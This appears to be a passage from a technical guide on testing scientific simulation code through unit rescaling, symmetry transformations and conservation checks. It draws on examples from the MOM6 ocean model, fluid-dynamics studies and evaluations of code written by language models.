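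The follow-up run uses units of 4 seconds for time, 8 metres for horizontal length and 2 metres for height. Δt is therefore 15, Δx is 125 and the rise is 0.01. The unit of g has to be horizontal length squared, divided by height and by time squared, so g becomes 4.9. The velocity falls by 0.00588 in units of 8 metres per 4 seconds, which is again 0.01176 m/s. If the programmer had left out Δt, the two runs would have given falls of 0.000196 and 0.000784 m/s.

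MOM6 uses powers of 2 because computers store each number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent of 2. Multiplying by 8 adds 3 to the exponent and leaves the digits of the fraction unchanged, so later additions and multiplications round the same way. Multiplying by 100 would change the digits and therefore the rounding. With powers of 2, the test needs no tolerance. MOM6 gives identical answers for factors from 2⁻¹⁴⁰ to 2¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁴² to 10⁴².

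Some combinations of scaling factors can hide a fault. If the tester multiplies all lengths by 2² and all times by 2¹, velocities (length divided by time) are also multiplied by 2¹, so code that adds a velocity to a time will pass. With 2⁶ for lengths and 2⁴ for times, velocities are multiplied by 2² and the same code fails. The tester can also avoid the problem by rescaling one basic quantity at a time in separate runs, since two different units must differ in at least one basic quantity.

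To rescale everything in one run, MOM6 checks the chosen factors against a list of more than 100 unit combinations. In *MOM_check_scaling.F90*, each combination has a weight that roughly reflects how often it occurs in the code, such as 264 for horizontal velocity and 244 for depth. Whenever two combinations share a factor, the program multiplies their weights and adds the product to a total penalty, so a clash between velocity and depth would add 64,416. *MOM_unique_scales.F90* then tries other exponents, from −40 to 40, for one quantity at a time. It keeps the change that reduces the penalty most, repeats the search up to 24 times, and prints the best set of exponents it found.

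### Faults found in MOM6

The test and the work of preparing the code for it have revealed several faults. GitHub's *merge origin dev/gfdl#2* (2020), a log of changes to MOM6, describes one in the code that carries heat and salt along with the water. To avoid dividing by zero, a programmer had added a negligible thickness to the volume of a grid cell. The correction did not change the results of the standard test cases, though it could matter where layers are extremely thin. It also let the developers rescale lengths over a much larger range. A term this small may not change any stored digit under modest rescaling, so extreme factors are worth trying too.

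The log also lists an inconsistent formula in the code that calculates how differences in current speed mix the water. That code solves an equation with Newton's method, and according to MOM6's *MOM_kappa_shear.F90*, the fault makes the corrections too small when the vertical spacing exceeds one metre. The fault is probably a unit error, since nothing in the physics makes one metre special. MOM6 keeps the old formula as an option.

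*Verification and Validation of MOM6* (Adcroft, Hallberg and Ward, 2020) shows a fault that someone noticed while adding the scale factors, before the test could detect it. The code added `0.5**KS_extra` to a diffusivity, a measure of how quickly the water mixes. In Fortran, `**` means "to the power of", but the programmer almost certainly meant to multiply by 0.5. For an extra diffusivity of 0.00001 m²/s, the code added almost exactly 1 instead of the correct 0.000005.

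Some of the mistakes were in the conversions themselves. *Refactor ice shelf rescaling and diagnostic calcs* (Hallberg-NOAA, 2025) added several missing conversion factors for rates of change in ice shelf mass, after which the outputs passed the test. *+Fix multiple bugs when MEKE_GM_SRC_ALT is True* (Hallberg-NOAA) corrected two incorrect scale factors. Such errors don't affect ordinary simulations, where every scale factor is 1, but they can cause false alarms in the test.

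It's not clear how many faults the test has found in total. By June 2020, MOM6's whole set of tests had led to more than 40 fixes, but Adcroft and colleagues did not count those from rescaling separately.

### The limits of exact agreement

A tester can use powers of 2 without modifying the program if all the constants with units are inputs. For the pendulum, the test looks like this:

```python
def rescaling_test(period, length, g, a=7, b=3):
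    source = period(length, g)
    follow_up = period(length * 2.0**a, g * 2.0**(a - 2*b))
    return follow_up == source * 2.0**b
```

The follow-up run multiplies lengths by 2ᵃ and times by 2ᵇ. Because g is a length divided by a time squared, its factor is 2ᵃ⁻²ᵇ.

Square roots can break the exact agreement. The square root of 2ⁿx is 2ⁿᐟ²√x. If n is even, only the exponent of the stored number changes, but if n is odd, the result contains an extra factor of √2, which changes the digits. Code that calculates √(L/g) passes the test above because L/g grows by a factor of 2⁶. Calculating √L/√g is equally correct, but L grows by a factor of 2⁷ and g by a factor of 2¹, so the final answer may differ in the last digit. An even value for a prevents this false alarm. Cube roots need exponents that are multiples of three.

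MOM6 has a similar problem when it takes the square root of a height times a layer thickness, because it rescales the two separately. The code first converts the height to units of thickness, so the root acts on a squared unit.

Very large factors can cause overflow, where a number becomes too big to store. The limit in double precision is about 2¹⁰²⁴. MOM6's *MOM_unit_scaling.F90* accepts scaling factors from 2⁻³⁰⁰ to 2³⁰⁰, but some of the model's formulas contain the fourth power of a length, which could grow by a factor of 2¹²⁰⁰. Totals over the whole ocean overflow sooner, because MOM6 adds them in a special format with a limit of about 3 × 10⁴⁸. The developers therefore undo the rescaling before calculating these totals.

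Numbers smaller than about 2⁻¹⁰²² lose digits and eventually become zero, which is called underflow. A tiny velocity might then become zero in one run but not in the other. MOM6 can set velocities below a chosen threshold to zero and rescale the threshold too, so that the cutoff is the same physical speed in both runs.

Converting degrees Celsius to kelvin requires adding 273.15, which can't be done by multiplying by a power of 2. As Hallberg and colleagues note, such a change alters the results at the level of rounding error. Ordinary conversions such as metres to feet do too, so tests that use them need a small tolerance.

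### Constants that cause false alarms

Correct code can fail a rescaling test if it contains a number with units that the tester hasn't converted. It helps to ask the language model that writes the code to make every such number an input. If the test still fails, the right response depends on what the number is for.

**Absolute error tolerances.** An adaptive solver adjusts its time step to keep the estimated error small. A common rule is to accept a step if the estimated error in y is below a + r|y|. The relative tolerance r has no units, but the absolute tolerance a has the same units as y. If a is 10⁻⁶ and y is in metres, the solver allows an error of about a micrometre when y is near zero. If the follow-up run uses kilometres with the same a, the solver allows about a millimetre. The follow-up run will probably take longer steps and give a slightly different answer, although both runs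 meet the accuracy requested.

The tester should convert the absolute tolerance a along with y, and should also convert any fixed starting or maximum step. Position and velocity need separate absolute tolerances. If the conversion factors are powers of 2, the solver should then take the same steps in both runs and give identical digits. Setting a to zero also removes the dependence on units, but a purely relative tolerance cannot be met when the answer is zero.

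Sometimes the violation points to a real defect. Suppose a simulation in metres tracks a movement of 10⁻⁸ metres with a = 10⁻⁶. The permitted error is a hundred times the movement, so the source run may be badly wrong. Converting a to the new units would make the test pass but leave the problem in place. Before converting a, the tester should check that it is much smaller than the quantities of interest.

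**Small constants that prevent division by zero.** Programmers often add a number such as 10⁻¹⁰ to a denominator. This number has the denominator's units, so the usual response is to convert it. NOAA-GFDL (2021), a presentation on MOM6, shows a minimum velocity of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s with the conversion factor written next to it. The constant is a defect if its units don't match the denominator's, as when MOM6 added a thickness to a volume, or if it isn't small compared with the denominator. For example, 10⁻¹⁰ kg is negligible next to the mass of a planet but far larger than the mass of a water molecule, about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ kg.

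**Fixed cut-offs.** Some cut-offs are physical, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and the tester should convert them. Others exist for numerical reasons. In TORAX, a simulator of fusion plasmas, one solver stops adjusting its solution when no correction exceeds 10⁻⁷, to avoid an infinite loop. If the corrections have units, this limit does too. Converting it is right in principle, but the tester should first run the test once with the old value. If the output changes noticeably, the result depends on an arbitrary number, which may be a real defect.

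A user of the Regional Ocean Modeling System (ROMS) described such a case on its forum. The model sets a minimum for turbulent energy, and the user found that the suggested value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ could cause far too much mixing in the deep ocean. A rescaling test would still pass if it converted this minimum correctly.

**Empirical formulas.** Engineers estimate the speed of water in an open channel with Manning's formula,

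v = R^(2/3) S^(1/2)/n

where R is the channel's cross-sectional area divided by the length of its wetted edge, S is the slope and n is a measure of roughness. In this form it works only in metres and seconds. For feet, it needs an extra factor of about 1.49. A program that uses the formula correctly will fail if the tester changes the units inside it.

Here the tester should exclude the formula from the rescaling. The program converts the formula's inputs to metres and seconds just before applying it and converts the result back afterwards, so the rescaled run still tests the code around it. MOM6's developers exclude the formula for the density of seawater from rescaling, along with an external package for vertical mixing. The tester can check the formula itself against published values. If a violation remains, the program may be passing values to the formula in the wrong units, which is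 a real defect.

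## Rotating, shifting and relabelling the input

Changing the units, turning the coordinate axes, moving the origin or renumbering the particles changes the numbers that describe a system but not the system itself. Three stars that attract each other follow the same orbits whichever way the x-axis points, so a simulation of them should produce the same orbits in any coordinates.

### Transforming the whole problem

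In a symmetry test, the tester runs the program, transforms the whole input, runs it again, and transforms the output back before comparing. For a rotation of the three stars, the test looks like this:

```python
def rotation_test(simulate, mass, pos, vel, R, tol=1e-8):
    source = simulate(mass, pos, vel)
    follow_up = simulate(mass, pos @ R.T, vel @ R.T)
    return abs(follow_up @ R - source).max() <= tol
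```

Each row of `pos` and `vel` holds the three components for one star, and `simulate` returns the final positions. Multiplying by `R.T` rotates the input, and multiplying by `R` rotates the output back. The tolerance should be looser for adaptive solvers because many of them set the permitted error separately for each component and so take slightly different steps in the rotated run.

Most problems have more inputs to transform than this. In a simulation of smoke in a room, the tester has to rotate the walls, the initial smoke, the velocity of the air and the draught from the window. If the draught keeps its old direction, the two runs describe different rooms and correct code will fail the test.

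Rotating a vector field means rotating the vectors as well as their positions. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the value at the point (x, y) to (−y, x). A temperature keeps its value, but a wind with components (u, v) must also become (−v, u), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). A tester who forgets the minus sign gets (1, 3), which is a reflection, and the test itself is wrong. Applying the transformation twice can reveal this mistake, because two quarter turns should reverse every vector, but without the minus sign the second application restores the original.

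A tester who reflects an ocean from east to west must also change the sign of F, the quantity that represents the Earth's rotation, because the mirror image of a planet spins in the opposite direction.

### Faults that each change can expose

| Change | Easily forgotten | Example of a fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Grid spacing in each direction | The code uses the x spacing for both directions |
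| Reflection | Sign of anything that describes spin | A loop skips the cells along one wall |
| Translation | Positions of walls and heat sources | A force depends on distance from the origin |
| Constant velocity | Moving walls, total energy | Air resistance ignores the motion of the air |
| Renumbering | Masses, lists of neighbours | The code moves one particle before calculating the force on the next |
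| Time reversal | Direction of magnetic fields | A term adds friction that the equations do not contain |

A bug that uses the x spacing for both directions has no effect on square cells, so the test needs cells that are longer in one direction than the other. Small translations are best, because adding 10⁸ metres to positions of about one metre leaves only about eight correct decimal places. On a grid, the shift should be a whole number of cells, as in the wrap-around test of the cyclic ocean.

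The renumbering fault in the table is easy to make. Suppose two particles at 0 and 1 should each move a tenth of the way towards the other, to 0.1 and 0.9. If the code updates the first particle's position before calculating the distance for the second, it calculates 0.9 instead of 1 and moves the second particle to 0.91. Swapping the particles' numbers gives 0.09 and 0.9, which reveals the mistake. However, some methods for solving large sets of equations use the newest values on purpose, so their answers may depend on the numbering, but only within the solver's stopping tolerance.

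When renumbering the nodes of a mesh, the tester also has to update the list of which nodes form each element and the list of nodes with fixed values. The corners of each element should stay in the same clockwise or anticlockwise order, because many programs use that order to work out the sign of the element's area.

A time-reversal test starts the follow-up run from the final state of the source run, with every velocity reversed. After the same length of time, everything should be back where it began. This holds for planets or frictionless springs but not for heat conduction, which has a preferred direction in time. It also depends on the numerical method. Euler's method, the simplest, updates position and velocity using their values at the start of each step. For a mass on a spring with the equation x″ = −x, running n steps of length h forward and n back multiplies the starting position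 and velocity by

(1 + h²)ⁿ.

With 1,000 steps of 0.01, the mass returns 10.5% too far from the centre, even though the code contains no mistake. With 2,000 steps of 0.005, the discrepancy is 5.1%. With the leapfrog method, which is common in orbit simulations, the mass returns to the start apart from rounding error.

Some faults have the same symmetry as the problem, so these tests miss them. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) sets language models 33 programming tasks in structural mechanics. One task is to calculate the stiffness of a beam from inputs that include I_y, which determines the beam's resistance to bending in the z direction, and I_z, which does the same for the y direction. The benchmark includes a faulty version that swaps the two, to check the tests that models write. In one of the benchmark's examples, the swap makes the beam bend a third too little under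 a load in the z direction.

Rotating the beam a quarter turn about its long axis does not reveal that the code has swapped the second moments of area, I_y and I_z. The tester exchanges the two values and rotates the load, but the faulty code swaps them in both runs, so the deflections match. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues detect the fault by comparing the deflection with a textbook formula. A metamorphic relation that predicts whether the deflection rises or falls would also work. Raising I_y alone should reduce bending in the z direction, but it has no effect there in the faulty code.

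### Rotating the ocean in MOM6

The developers of the ocean model MOM6 run a rotation test alongside the rescaling test. Adcroft and colleagues explain that the rotation test turns the arrays that describe the ocean, including the sea floor, the winds and the coordinates. The physical ocean stays the same, but data stored along the first index of an array moves to the second. NOAA-GFDL lists separate rules for scalars, vectors and pairs of arrays. For example, the widths of a grid cell in the two directions are a pair, and they swap places without changing sign.

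According to Hallberg and colleagues, the results are identical to the last bit after rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The test rules out indexing errors in the horizontal directions and checks that the equations for the two velocity components are consistent. Programmers often write one of these equations by copying and editing the other, so mistakes are likely. In one example from Adcroft and colleagues, the code added a term for one direction and subtracted the matching term for the other. In another, a loop started one cell too late and left out a column of values.

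Exact agreement requires some changes to the code. MOM6 carries heat and salt first along one direction and then along the other, and the order slightly affects the answer. MOM6 therefore swaps the order after an odd number of quarter turns. Without the swap, the results would differ by more than rounding error, and correct code would fail the test.

The way a sum is grouped can change its result, because computers round after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Suppose the code averages the values at the four corners of a square. If it adds the bottom two, then the top two, and then the two totals, a quarter turn makes it add columns instead of rows, which can change the average. If it pairs opposite corners, a quarter turn keeps the same pairs and changes only the order of addition, so the result is identical because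 a + b always equals b + a.

### When the order of addition changes the flow

Differences in the last digit can grow until they dominate the output. Fleischmann's thesis, *Robust Methods for the Computation of Compressible Flows with High-Resolution Schemes* (2021), which reprints a 2019 paper with Stefan Adami and Nikolaus Adams, shows how this happens. One simulation starts with a diamond of thin gas at the centre of a square box of denser gas. The dense gas rushes inwards, shock waves bounce off the walls, and a jet forms along each diagonal. The starting conditions are symmetric about the diagonals, so the jets should stay on them, but in some runs they drifted away.

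The cause was a sum of four terms, for density, momentum along x, momentum along y and energy. In two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal, the x and y momenta swap. The program therefore added the same numbers in a different order and sometimes got a different last digit. The flow was unstable, so the discrepancy grew. Older methods had hidden the problem because their truncation error smooths out small disturbances.

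The remedy in two dimensions was to add the two momentum terms together first. In three dimensions no single bracketing works, so the team calculated

s₁ = (a + b) + c, s₂ = (c + a) + b, s₃ = (b + c) + a

and used the average of the largest and the smallest. This gives the same result whatever order a, b and c come in, and it added no more than 10% to the running time. With these changes, even a simulation on a grid of 4,096 by 16,384 cells stayed exactly symmetric.

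The input and the compiler can cause the same problem. In another of the team's simulations, the flow became visibly lopsided when the starting conditions used too few digits of π, and the error became negligible only with 12 or more digits. Compilers sometimes rearrange sums to make a program faster. Adcroft and colleagues warn that the `-Ofast` option of GNU's Fortran compiler lets it ignore brackets, and that Intel's compiler follows them only when instructed to.

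Few generated programs will follow such strict rules, so a tester should expect small violations. Comparing the runs after one or two time steps usually shows what caused a violation. At that stage, rounding error affects only the last few digits, while a wrong sign or a skipped row typically has a much larger effect.

### Angles that the grid cannot match

A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, but not after a 45-degree turn. The truncation error of most grid methods depends on direction, so a correct program gives slightly different answers when the tester rotates the problem by an angle like 45 degrees.

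The five-point Laplacian is a simple case. Many programs for heat, waves or electric fields use it to approximate ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂y² from the value at a grid point and its four nearest neighbours:

[f(x+h, y) + f(x−h, y) + f(x, y+h) + f(x, y−h) − 4f(x, y)]/h²

where h is the grid spacing. Suppose f is a plane wave, cos(kₓx + k_y y), with wavenumber k = √(kₓ² + k_y²). The exact answer is −k²f, and the formula gives

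−(4/h²)[sin²(kₓh/2) + sin²(k_y h/2)] f.

A wave along the x-axis has kₓ = k and k_y = 0, while a wave along the diagonal has kₓ = k_y = k/√2. The table shows how far the size of the result falls below the exact value.

| k × h | Grid points per wavelength | Error along an axis | Error along a diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 25.1 | 0.52% | 0.26% |

Turning the wave by 45 degrees therefore changes the answer by about 1% on the coarser grid, even though the code is correct. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would work for a quarter turn here, but the correct code would fail it after an eighth of a turn. For small kh, the error is approximately (kh)²/12 along an axis and half that along a diagonal, so halving the spacing cuts both errors, and the gap between them, to about a quarter. The error from a mistake in the formula, such as a 3 in place of the 4, would not shrink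 in this way.

Turns of 45 degrees also have practical drawbacks. The corners of a square region no longer fit the grid, and the tester has to interpolate between grid points to compare the outputs, which adds another error. Quarter turns are the better first test. Other angles are useful mainly for measuring how strongly the results depend on the grid's direction.

### The dispute over constant velocity

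The laws of motion are the same at any constant velocity, a property called Galilean invariance. To test whether code respects it, the tester adds the same velocity U to everything in the input and checks that the output is the same apart from the added motion.

*A new Eulerian model for viscous and heat conducting compressible flow*, a 2018 paper on fluid equations, writes out the change of variables. In one dimension it is x = ξ + Ut, t = τ and u = u′ + U, where ξ, τ and u′ are the position, time and velocity that a moving observer measures. The time derivative ∂/∂t becomes ∂/∂τ − U ∂/∂ξ. In the equation for conservation of mass,

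∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0,

the first term therefore gains −U ∂ρ/∂ξ and the second gains +U ∂ρ/∂ξ. These cancel, so the equation keeps its form. If the program takes total energy as an input, the tester has to recalculate it, because kinetic energy depends on velocity.

On a fixed grid the cancellation is only approximate. *E pur si muove* (Springel, 2009) described this as perhaps the most serious problem of fixed-grid codes in astrophysics, since galaxies often move much faster than sound travels through their gas. One of Springel's tests simulated a band of dense gas sliding past thinner gas. A small sideways disturbance should grow into rolling waves (the Kelvin–Helmholtz instability). When the whole system also moved across the grid at about seven times the speed of sound, the waves did not form.

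Robertson, Kravtsov and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Eulerian Hydrodynamics and Galilean Invariance*, repeated the test with a different code. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells they got the same result, but on grids of 128 by 128 and 256 by 256 the waves appeared. They blamed truncation error, which blurs the boundary between the gases as these move through the grid. In the simplest method, the error acts like extra diffusion of strength

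α = ½ v Δx (1 − c)

where v is the speed, Δx the grid spacing and c the fraction of a cell that the gas crosses in one time step. More accurate methods blur less, but the effect still grows with speed and shrinks with spacing.

The original test was also poor because the boundary between the gases was perfectly sharp, which lets disturbances of every size grow. Even with no added velocity, each finer grid, up to 2,560 by 2,560 cells, produced new small eddies, so the tester had no settled answer to compare with. Robertson and colleagues replaced the sharp boundary with a gradual one and ran 24 simulations, on four grids and at six speeds up to 69 times the speed of sound. The waves formed in nearly all of them. The error fell roughly as the square of the grid spacing, and the runs at different speeds approached the same solution. At realistic speeds, a moving system needed two to four times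 as many cells in each direction as one at rest.

The developers of Athena, a fixed-grid code that Springel had also used, reached a similar conclusion in a note published by Princeton University. Their results at rest and at 100 times the speed of sound were almost identical when the boundary was spread over about two cells.

Both sides were partly right. The violation on a coarse grid is real, and *Convecting reference frames and invariant numerical models*, a 2013 paper, confirms that standard finite-difference methods do not preserve Galilean invariance exactly. Springel's solution was a grid that moves with the gas, which helps when a finer fixed grid would take too much computing time. But the violation comes from the method, not from a programming mistake. A tester who sees one should repeat the test on a finer grid before reporting a fault, using a problem whose solution converges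 as the grid is refined.

### Problems with mirror-image solutions

Some problems have more than one correct solution. Stand a thin steel ruler on end between two hinges and press down. If it is 30 cm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick, it stays straight up to a load of about 46 newtons, from Euler's formula

P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the cross-section and L is the length. Above that load it buckles to the left or to the right. The point at which one solution splits into several is called a bifurcation.

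Although the problem is symmetric, each buckled shape bends to one side. In a simulation of a perfect ruler, rounding error or the solver's starting guess may decide which side. Suppose the program bends the ruler to the left. Reflecting the input changes nothing, since a straight ruler is its own mirror image, so the program bends it to the left again. When the tester reflects this second output back, the ruler is bent to the right. An ordinary comparison with the first output would report a violation, although both answers are correct.

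The relation still holds for the set of all solutions. If S(x) is the set of solutions for input x and g is the reflection, then

S(g(x)) = g(S(x)).

To test this, the tester can start the solver from several guesses, some bent left and some bent right, and collect the different solutions it finds. The reflected problem should give the mirror images of these solutions. The solver may also find the straight ruler, which satisfies the equations above the critical load but buckles at the slightest push, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to count unstable solutions. A round rod can buckle in any direction, so it is easier to compare only the size of the deflection.

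Accepting either mirror image weakens the test, because a program that always bends the ruler to the left, even when a breeze pushes it to the right, could pass. A second test with a small sideways force, large enough to outweigh rounding error, is therefore worth adding. If the solver increases the load gradually from zero, the force determines which way the ruler bends. Reversing the force should then reverse the deflection, so the tester can compare single solutions again.

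## Checking conserved quantities

If no heat enters or leaves a rod, the total heat in it stays the same, even as its temperatures change. Mass, momentum, energy, electric charge and the total probability in quantum mechanics obey similar laws. A tester can therefore check whether a program loses mass or creates energy, which may indicate a fault, without knowing the correct solution.

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) recommends such checks for scripts that language models write for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. Eight models wrote scripts for three tasks, and the team compared each script with a checklist of correct settings. Only one of the 80 scripts for the hardest task, a high-speed impact, was fully correct. Each new task needs a new checklist, so the team proposes monitoring quantities such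 as energy and momentum during short runs instead. An expert still has to decide which checks suit a given simulation.

### Writing the balance

The general form of a conservation law is

change inside = inflow − outflow + sources

where anything that destroys the quantity counts as a negative source. Two of the LAMMPS tasks use a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to control the temperature. The energy of the atoms changes in a correct simulation of this kind, and the balance holds only if it includes what the thermostat supplied.

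| Quantity | What to add up | Terms that are easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Density times volume for each cell | Evaporation, chemical reactions |
| Momentum | Mass times velocity, separately for each direction | Gravity, forces from walls and supports |
| Energy | Kinetic, potential and internal energy | Thermostats, work done by moving walls |
| Charge | Charge density times volume for each cell | Current through electrodes |
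| Probability | Squared size of the wave function times volume for each cell | Absorbing layers at the edges |

Momentum balance requires the support forces on a structure at rest to cancel the loads. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues describe such equilibrium checks as an established way to verify mechanics code.

The tester should calculate the totals from the saved output and the task description rather than rely on the totals the program prints. Suppose a program divides a disc into rings of equal width. The outer rings have a larger area, but a faulty program might treat all the rings as equal in area, both when it moves material between them and when it prints the total. The printed total would then stay constant while the true mass changed.

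The comparison should begin with the input, not with the first saved output. Suppose the rod in the simulation without a time derivative starts at 20 degrees and its ends are held at 100 and 0 degrees. Its average temperature jumps to 50 degrees in the first step. After that, the temperatures stay constant and heat flows in at one end as fast as it flows out at the other, so a check that began with the first saved output would pass.

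An independent calculation has its own truncation error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* with neural networks trained to imitate simulations of flow past a cylinder. Because the fluid was incompressible, the same amount should enter and leave every small region. On their coarse mesh, even the reference data appeared to break this rule, and no absolute tolerance made sense. They could only check that the network's imbalance was not much larger than the reference data's. A closed region is an easier first test because the tester doesn't have to estimate flow across its boundary.

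### Using more than one run

Checking a balance within one run is, strictly speaking, an invariant check, which tests a property that every run should have. The tester can turn it into a metamorphic relation, which needs at least two runs, by splitting the region in two and comparing totals. This sometimes works even when a source term is unknown.

Suppose a radioactive tracer spreads through a closed box of air, and the tester doesn't know its decay rate. The source run simulates the whole box. Two follow-up runs simulate the left and right halves separately, each with the tracer that starts in that half and a solid wall at the cut. The tracer will spread differently near the new walls, but every atom is equally likely to decay wherever it is, so the two halves together should end up with as much tracer as the whole box. If the code leaks tracer at walls, the halves will lose more, because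 they have two extra walls.

A program with the wrong decay rate would pass this test, and a correct one would fail it if the tracer disappeared through collisions between pairs of its molecules, because the loss would then depend on its concentration.

### The link with symmetry

Noether's theorem applies to systems whose equations of motion follow from a single function, such as the Hamiltonian, which usually gives the total energy in terms of positions and momenta. For these systems, every continuous symmetry implies a conserved quantity. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, momentum if they are the same in all places, and angular momentum if they are the same in all directions. Code whose forces wrongly depend on distance from the origin will therefore usually fail both a translation test and a momentum check.

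The theorem doesn't cover friction. A sliding block obeys the same law today as tomorrow, but its kinetic energy falls. A reflection also doesn't imply a conserved quantity of this kind, because it is not a continuous change.

A numerical method can also have a symmetry without conserving the matching quantity. Take a planet with position r and velocity v, whose acceleration a always points towards the sun. Its angular momentum per unit mass is r × v. Euler's method with step h changes r to r + hv and v to v + ha, so the new value is

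(r + hv) × (v + ha) = r × v + h²(v × a).

The last term is an error, although the program passes a rotation test. If the program instead updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to move the planet, the extra term disappears, and the method conserves angular momentum exactly apart from rounding error. This second method, symplectic Euler, is the simplest of the symplectic methods, which preserve a geometric property of the exact motion. *From retraction maps to symplectic-momentum numerical integrators* (2024) gives the more general result that a symplectic method built to respect a symmetry automatically conserves the corresponding momentum.

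### Why finite-volume methods conserve mass

A finite-volume method divides space into cells and calculates how much material crosses each face between them. Take three cells in a row with closed ends. In one time step, an amount F₁ moves from the first cell to the second and F₂ from the second to the third. The changes in the three cells are

−F₁, F₁ − F₂ and F₂,

which add up to zero. With more cells, every flow still appears twice, once with each sign. Birken and Linders (2021), in *Conservative iterative methods for implicit discretizations of conservation laws*, show that the standard families of time-stepping methods preserve this cancellation. The total can change only through rounding error, so the tester can use a tolerance as tight as 10⁻¹² of the total in most double-precision programs.

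The cancellation works for any values of F₁ and F₂, including wrong ones. The following program moves a pulse of dye around a ring-shaped channel, but at twice the correct speed:

```python
def advect(u, speed, dx, dt, steps):
    for _ in range(steps):
        flux = 2 * speed * u    # fault: should be speed * u
        u = u - dt/dx * (flux - np.roll(flux, 1))
    return u
```

Suppose the channel is 10 metres long, the water moves at 1 m/s, and the pulse of dye starts at the 2-metre mark. After two seconds the pulse should be at 4 metres, but the program puts it at 6 metres, with exactly the right amount of dye.

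Tracking the pulse's centre of mass reveals the fault. Truncation error blurs the pulse, but with this numerical method the centre of mass should still move by the speed times the elapsed time. A metamorphic check also reveals the fault. Raising the speed by 0.5 m/s should move the pulse one metre further in two seconds, but the faulty program moves it two metres further.

Birken and Linders found a similar error in a real numerical technique. Implicit methods have to solve a set of equations at every time step, and programs usually do this by improving a guess repeatedly. One technique, called pseudo-time iteration, conserves mass however early it stops. But if it always stops after N iterations, then as the grid becomes finer, the result approaches a solution in which everything moves at c times the correct speed. For the simplest version,

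c = 1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ

where μ is the size of each iteration's step as a fraction of the time step. With three iterations and μ = ½, the pulse moves at 87.5% of the correct speed, however fine the grid. A single iteration with μ = 1 removes the error. Linders and Birken (2022), in *Locally conservative and flux consistent iterative methods*, extended the result to systems of equations, such as those for a gas. All the equations slow down by the same factor, as if time were passing too slowly, and every conserved total remains correct.

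Balance checks are better suited to finding faults at boundaries. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in one of their flow models. The mass check detected both faults in the boundary values and one that left the output in the wrong scale. It missed the other seven, including one that multiplied the output by a constant.

### Why symplectic methods keep energy errors small

Symplectic methods don't conserve energy exactly, but their energy error usually stays within a fixed range. A mass on a spring shows why. With the mass and the stiffness both equal to 1, symplectic Euler changes the momentum p to p − hx, then adds h times the new momentum to the position x. The energy is E = (x² + p²)/2. It varies slightly, but substituting the new values shows that

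x² + p² − hxp

is exactly the same after every step. The size of xp can never exceed E, so this constant always lies within hE of 2E. With h = 0.01, the energy can vary by only about 1%, whether the program takes ten steps or ten million.

*R-adaptive multisymplectic and variational integrators* (2013) explains the general reason. For a very long time, a symplectic method almost exactly follows the motion of a system with a slightly different energy function. The method conserves this slightly different energy, so the true energy stays close to its starting value. According to *Explicit Symplectic Integrators for Massive Point Vortex Dynamics* (2025), the energy error of a method of order p stays proportional to the time step to the power p. Many other methods have no such energy to conserve, so their errors can build up. For example, Euler's method adds a little energy to the spring at every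 step.

A tester should therefore require the energy error of a symplectic method to stay bounded, not to be zero. To guarantee this, the program generally needs a constant time step h, because ordinary methods for adjusting the step can bring the drift back. It must also solve any implicit equations accurately. *Symplectic Error of Implicit Symplectic Integrators* (Gajdoš, Brichta and Kučera, 2026) studies problems in which the new momentum appears on both sides of its own equation, as it can for a charged particle in the magnetic field of a fusion reactor. If the program improves its guess for the new momentum only M times, the method is no longer exactly symplectic, and the defect shrinks as hᴹ⁺¹. The paper notes that this is not common knowledge among users of these methods. If the energy drifts, a tester can raise M to check quickly whether the solver is the cause.

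### Matching the check to the method

The table lists the quantities that some common methods conserve to within rounding error. The entries apply when the boundaries are closed and each pair of particles exerts equal and opposite forces along the line joining them.

| Method | Conserved | Only approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite volume | Every quantity whose flows it tracks | Kinetic energy on its own |
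| Leapfrog with a constant step | Momentum and angular momentum | Energy, which varies within a narrow range |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta for orbits | Momentum | Energy and angular momentum, which drift slowly |
| Crank–Nicolson for a quantum wave | Probability, if it solves its equations fully | Speed of the wave |

Some correct methods give up exact conservation of one quantity to compute another more accurately. Suppose a gas is moving so fast that heat accounts for only 0.1% of its total energy. A program that tracks total energy has to subtract the kinetic energy to find the temperature, so a 0.1% error in the kinetic energy is about as large as all the heat. Tracking the heat separately gives better temperatures, but the program may no longer conserve total energy exactly. A test that requires exact conservation could then raise a false alarm.

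### When correct code fails the check

Often the balance is missing a term. The tester should count dye that leaves through an open boundary as outflow. Friction turns kinetic energy into heat, so a model that doesn't track heat loses energy. In that case, the tester can check that the energy never rises unless something supplies it. Many programs also smooth out small ripples with a filter or damp waves near the edges, and the tester should record what these steps remove.

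A correct simulation can fail a check if the tester chooses the wrong law. Li and colleagues rejected the rule for incompressible flow for air moving past a wing at close to the speed of sound. The density there typically varied by a factor of 2.25, so a correct simulation would have broken that rule. The correct mass balance multiplies the velocity by the density and includes the change in density over time.

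Resetting negative values to zero also changes a total. *Impact of numerical choices on water conservation in the E3SM Atmosphere Model* (Zhang, Rasch and colleagues, 2018) traced such an error in an early version of E3SM, a climate model. One part of the program sometimes removed more water from a place than was there, and another part reset the negative amount to zero, which created water. This was the largest of several errors that together came to about 0.1% of global rainfall. Over a century, that much extra water would raise the sea level by more than 10 centimetres, compared with an estimated rise of 17–20 centimetres in the twentieth century. Changing how the parts exchanged water cut the error by a factor of about 50.

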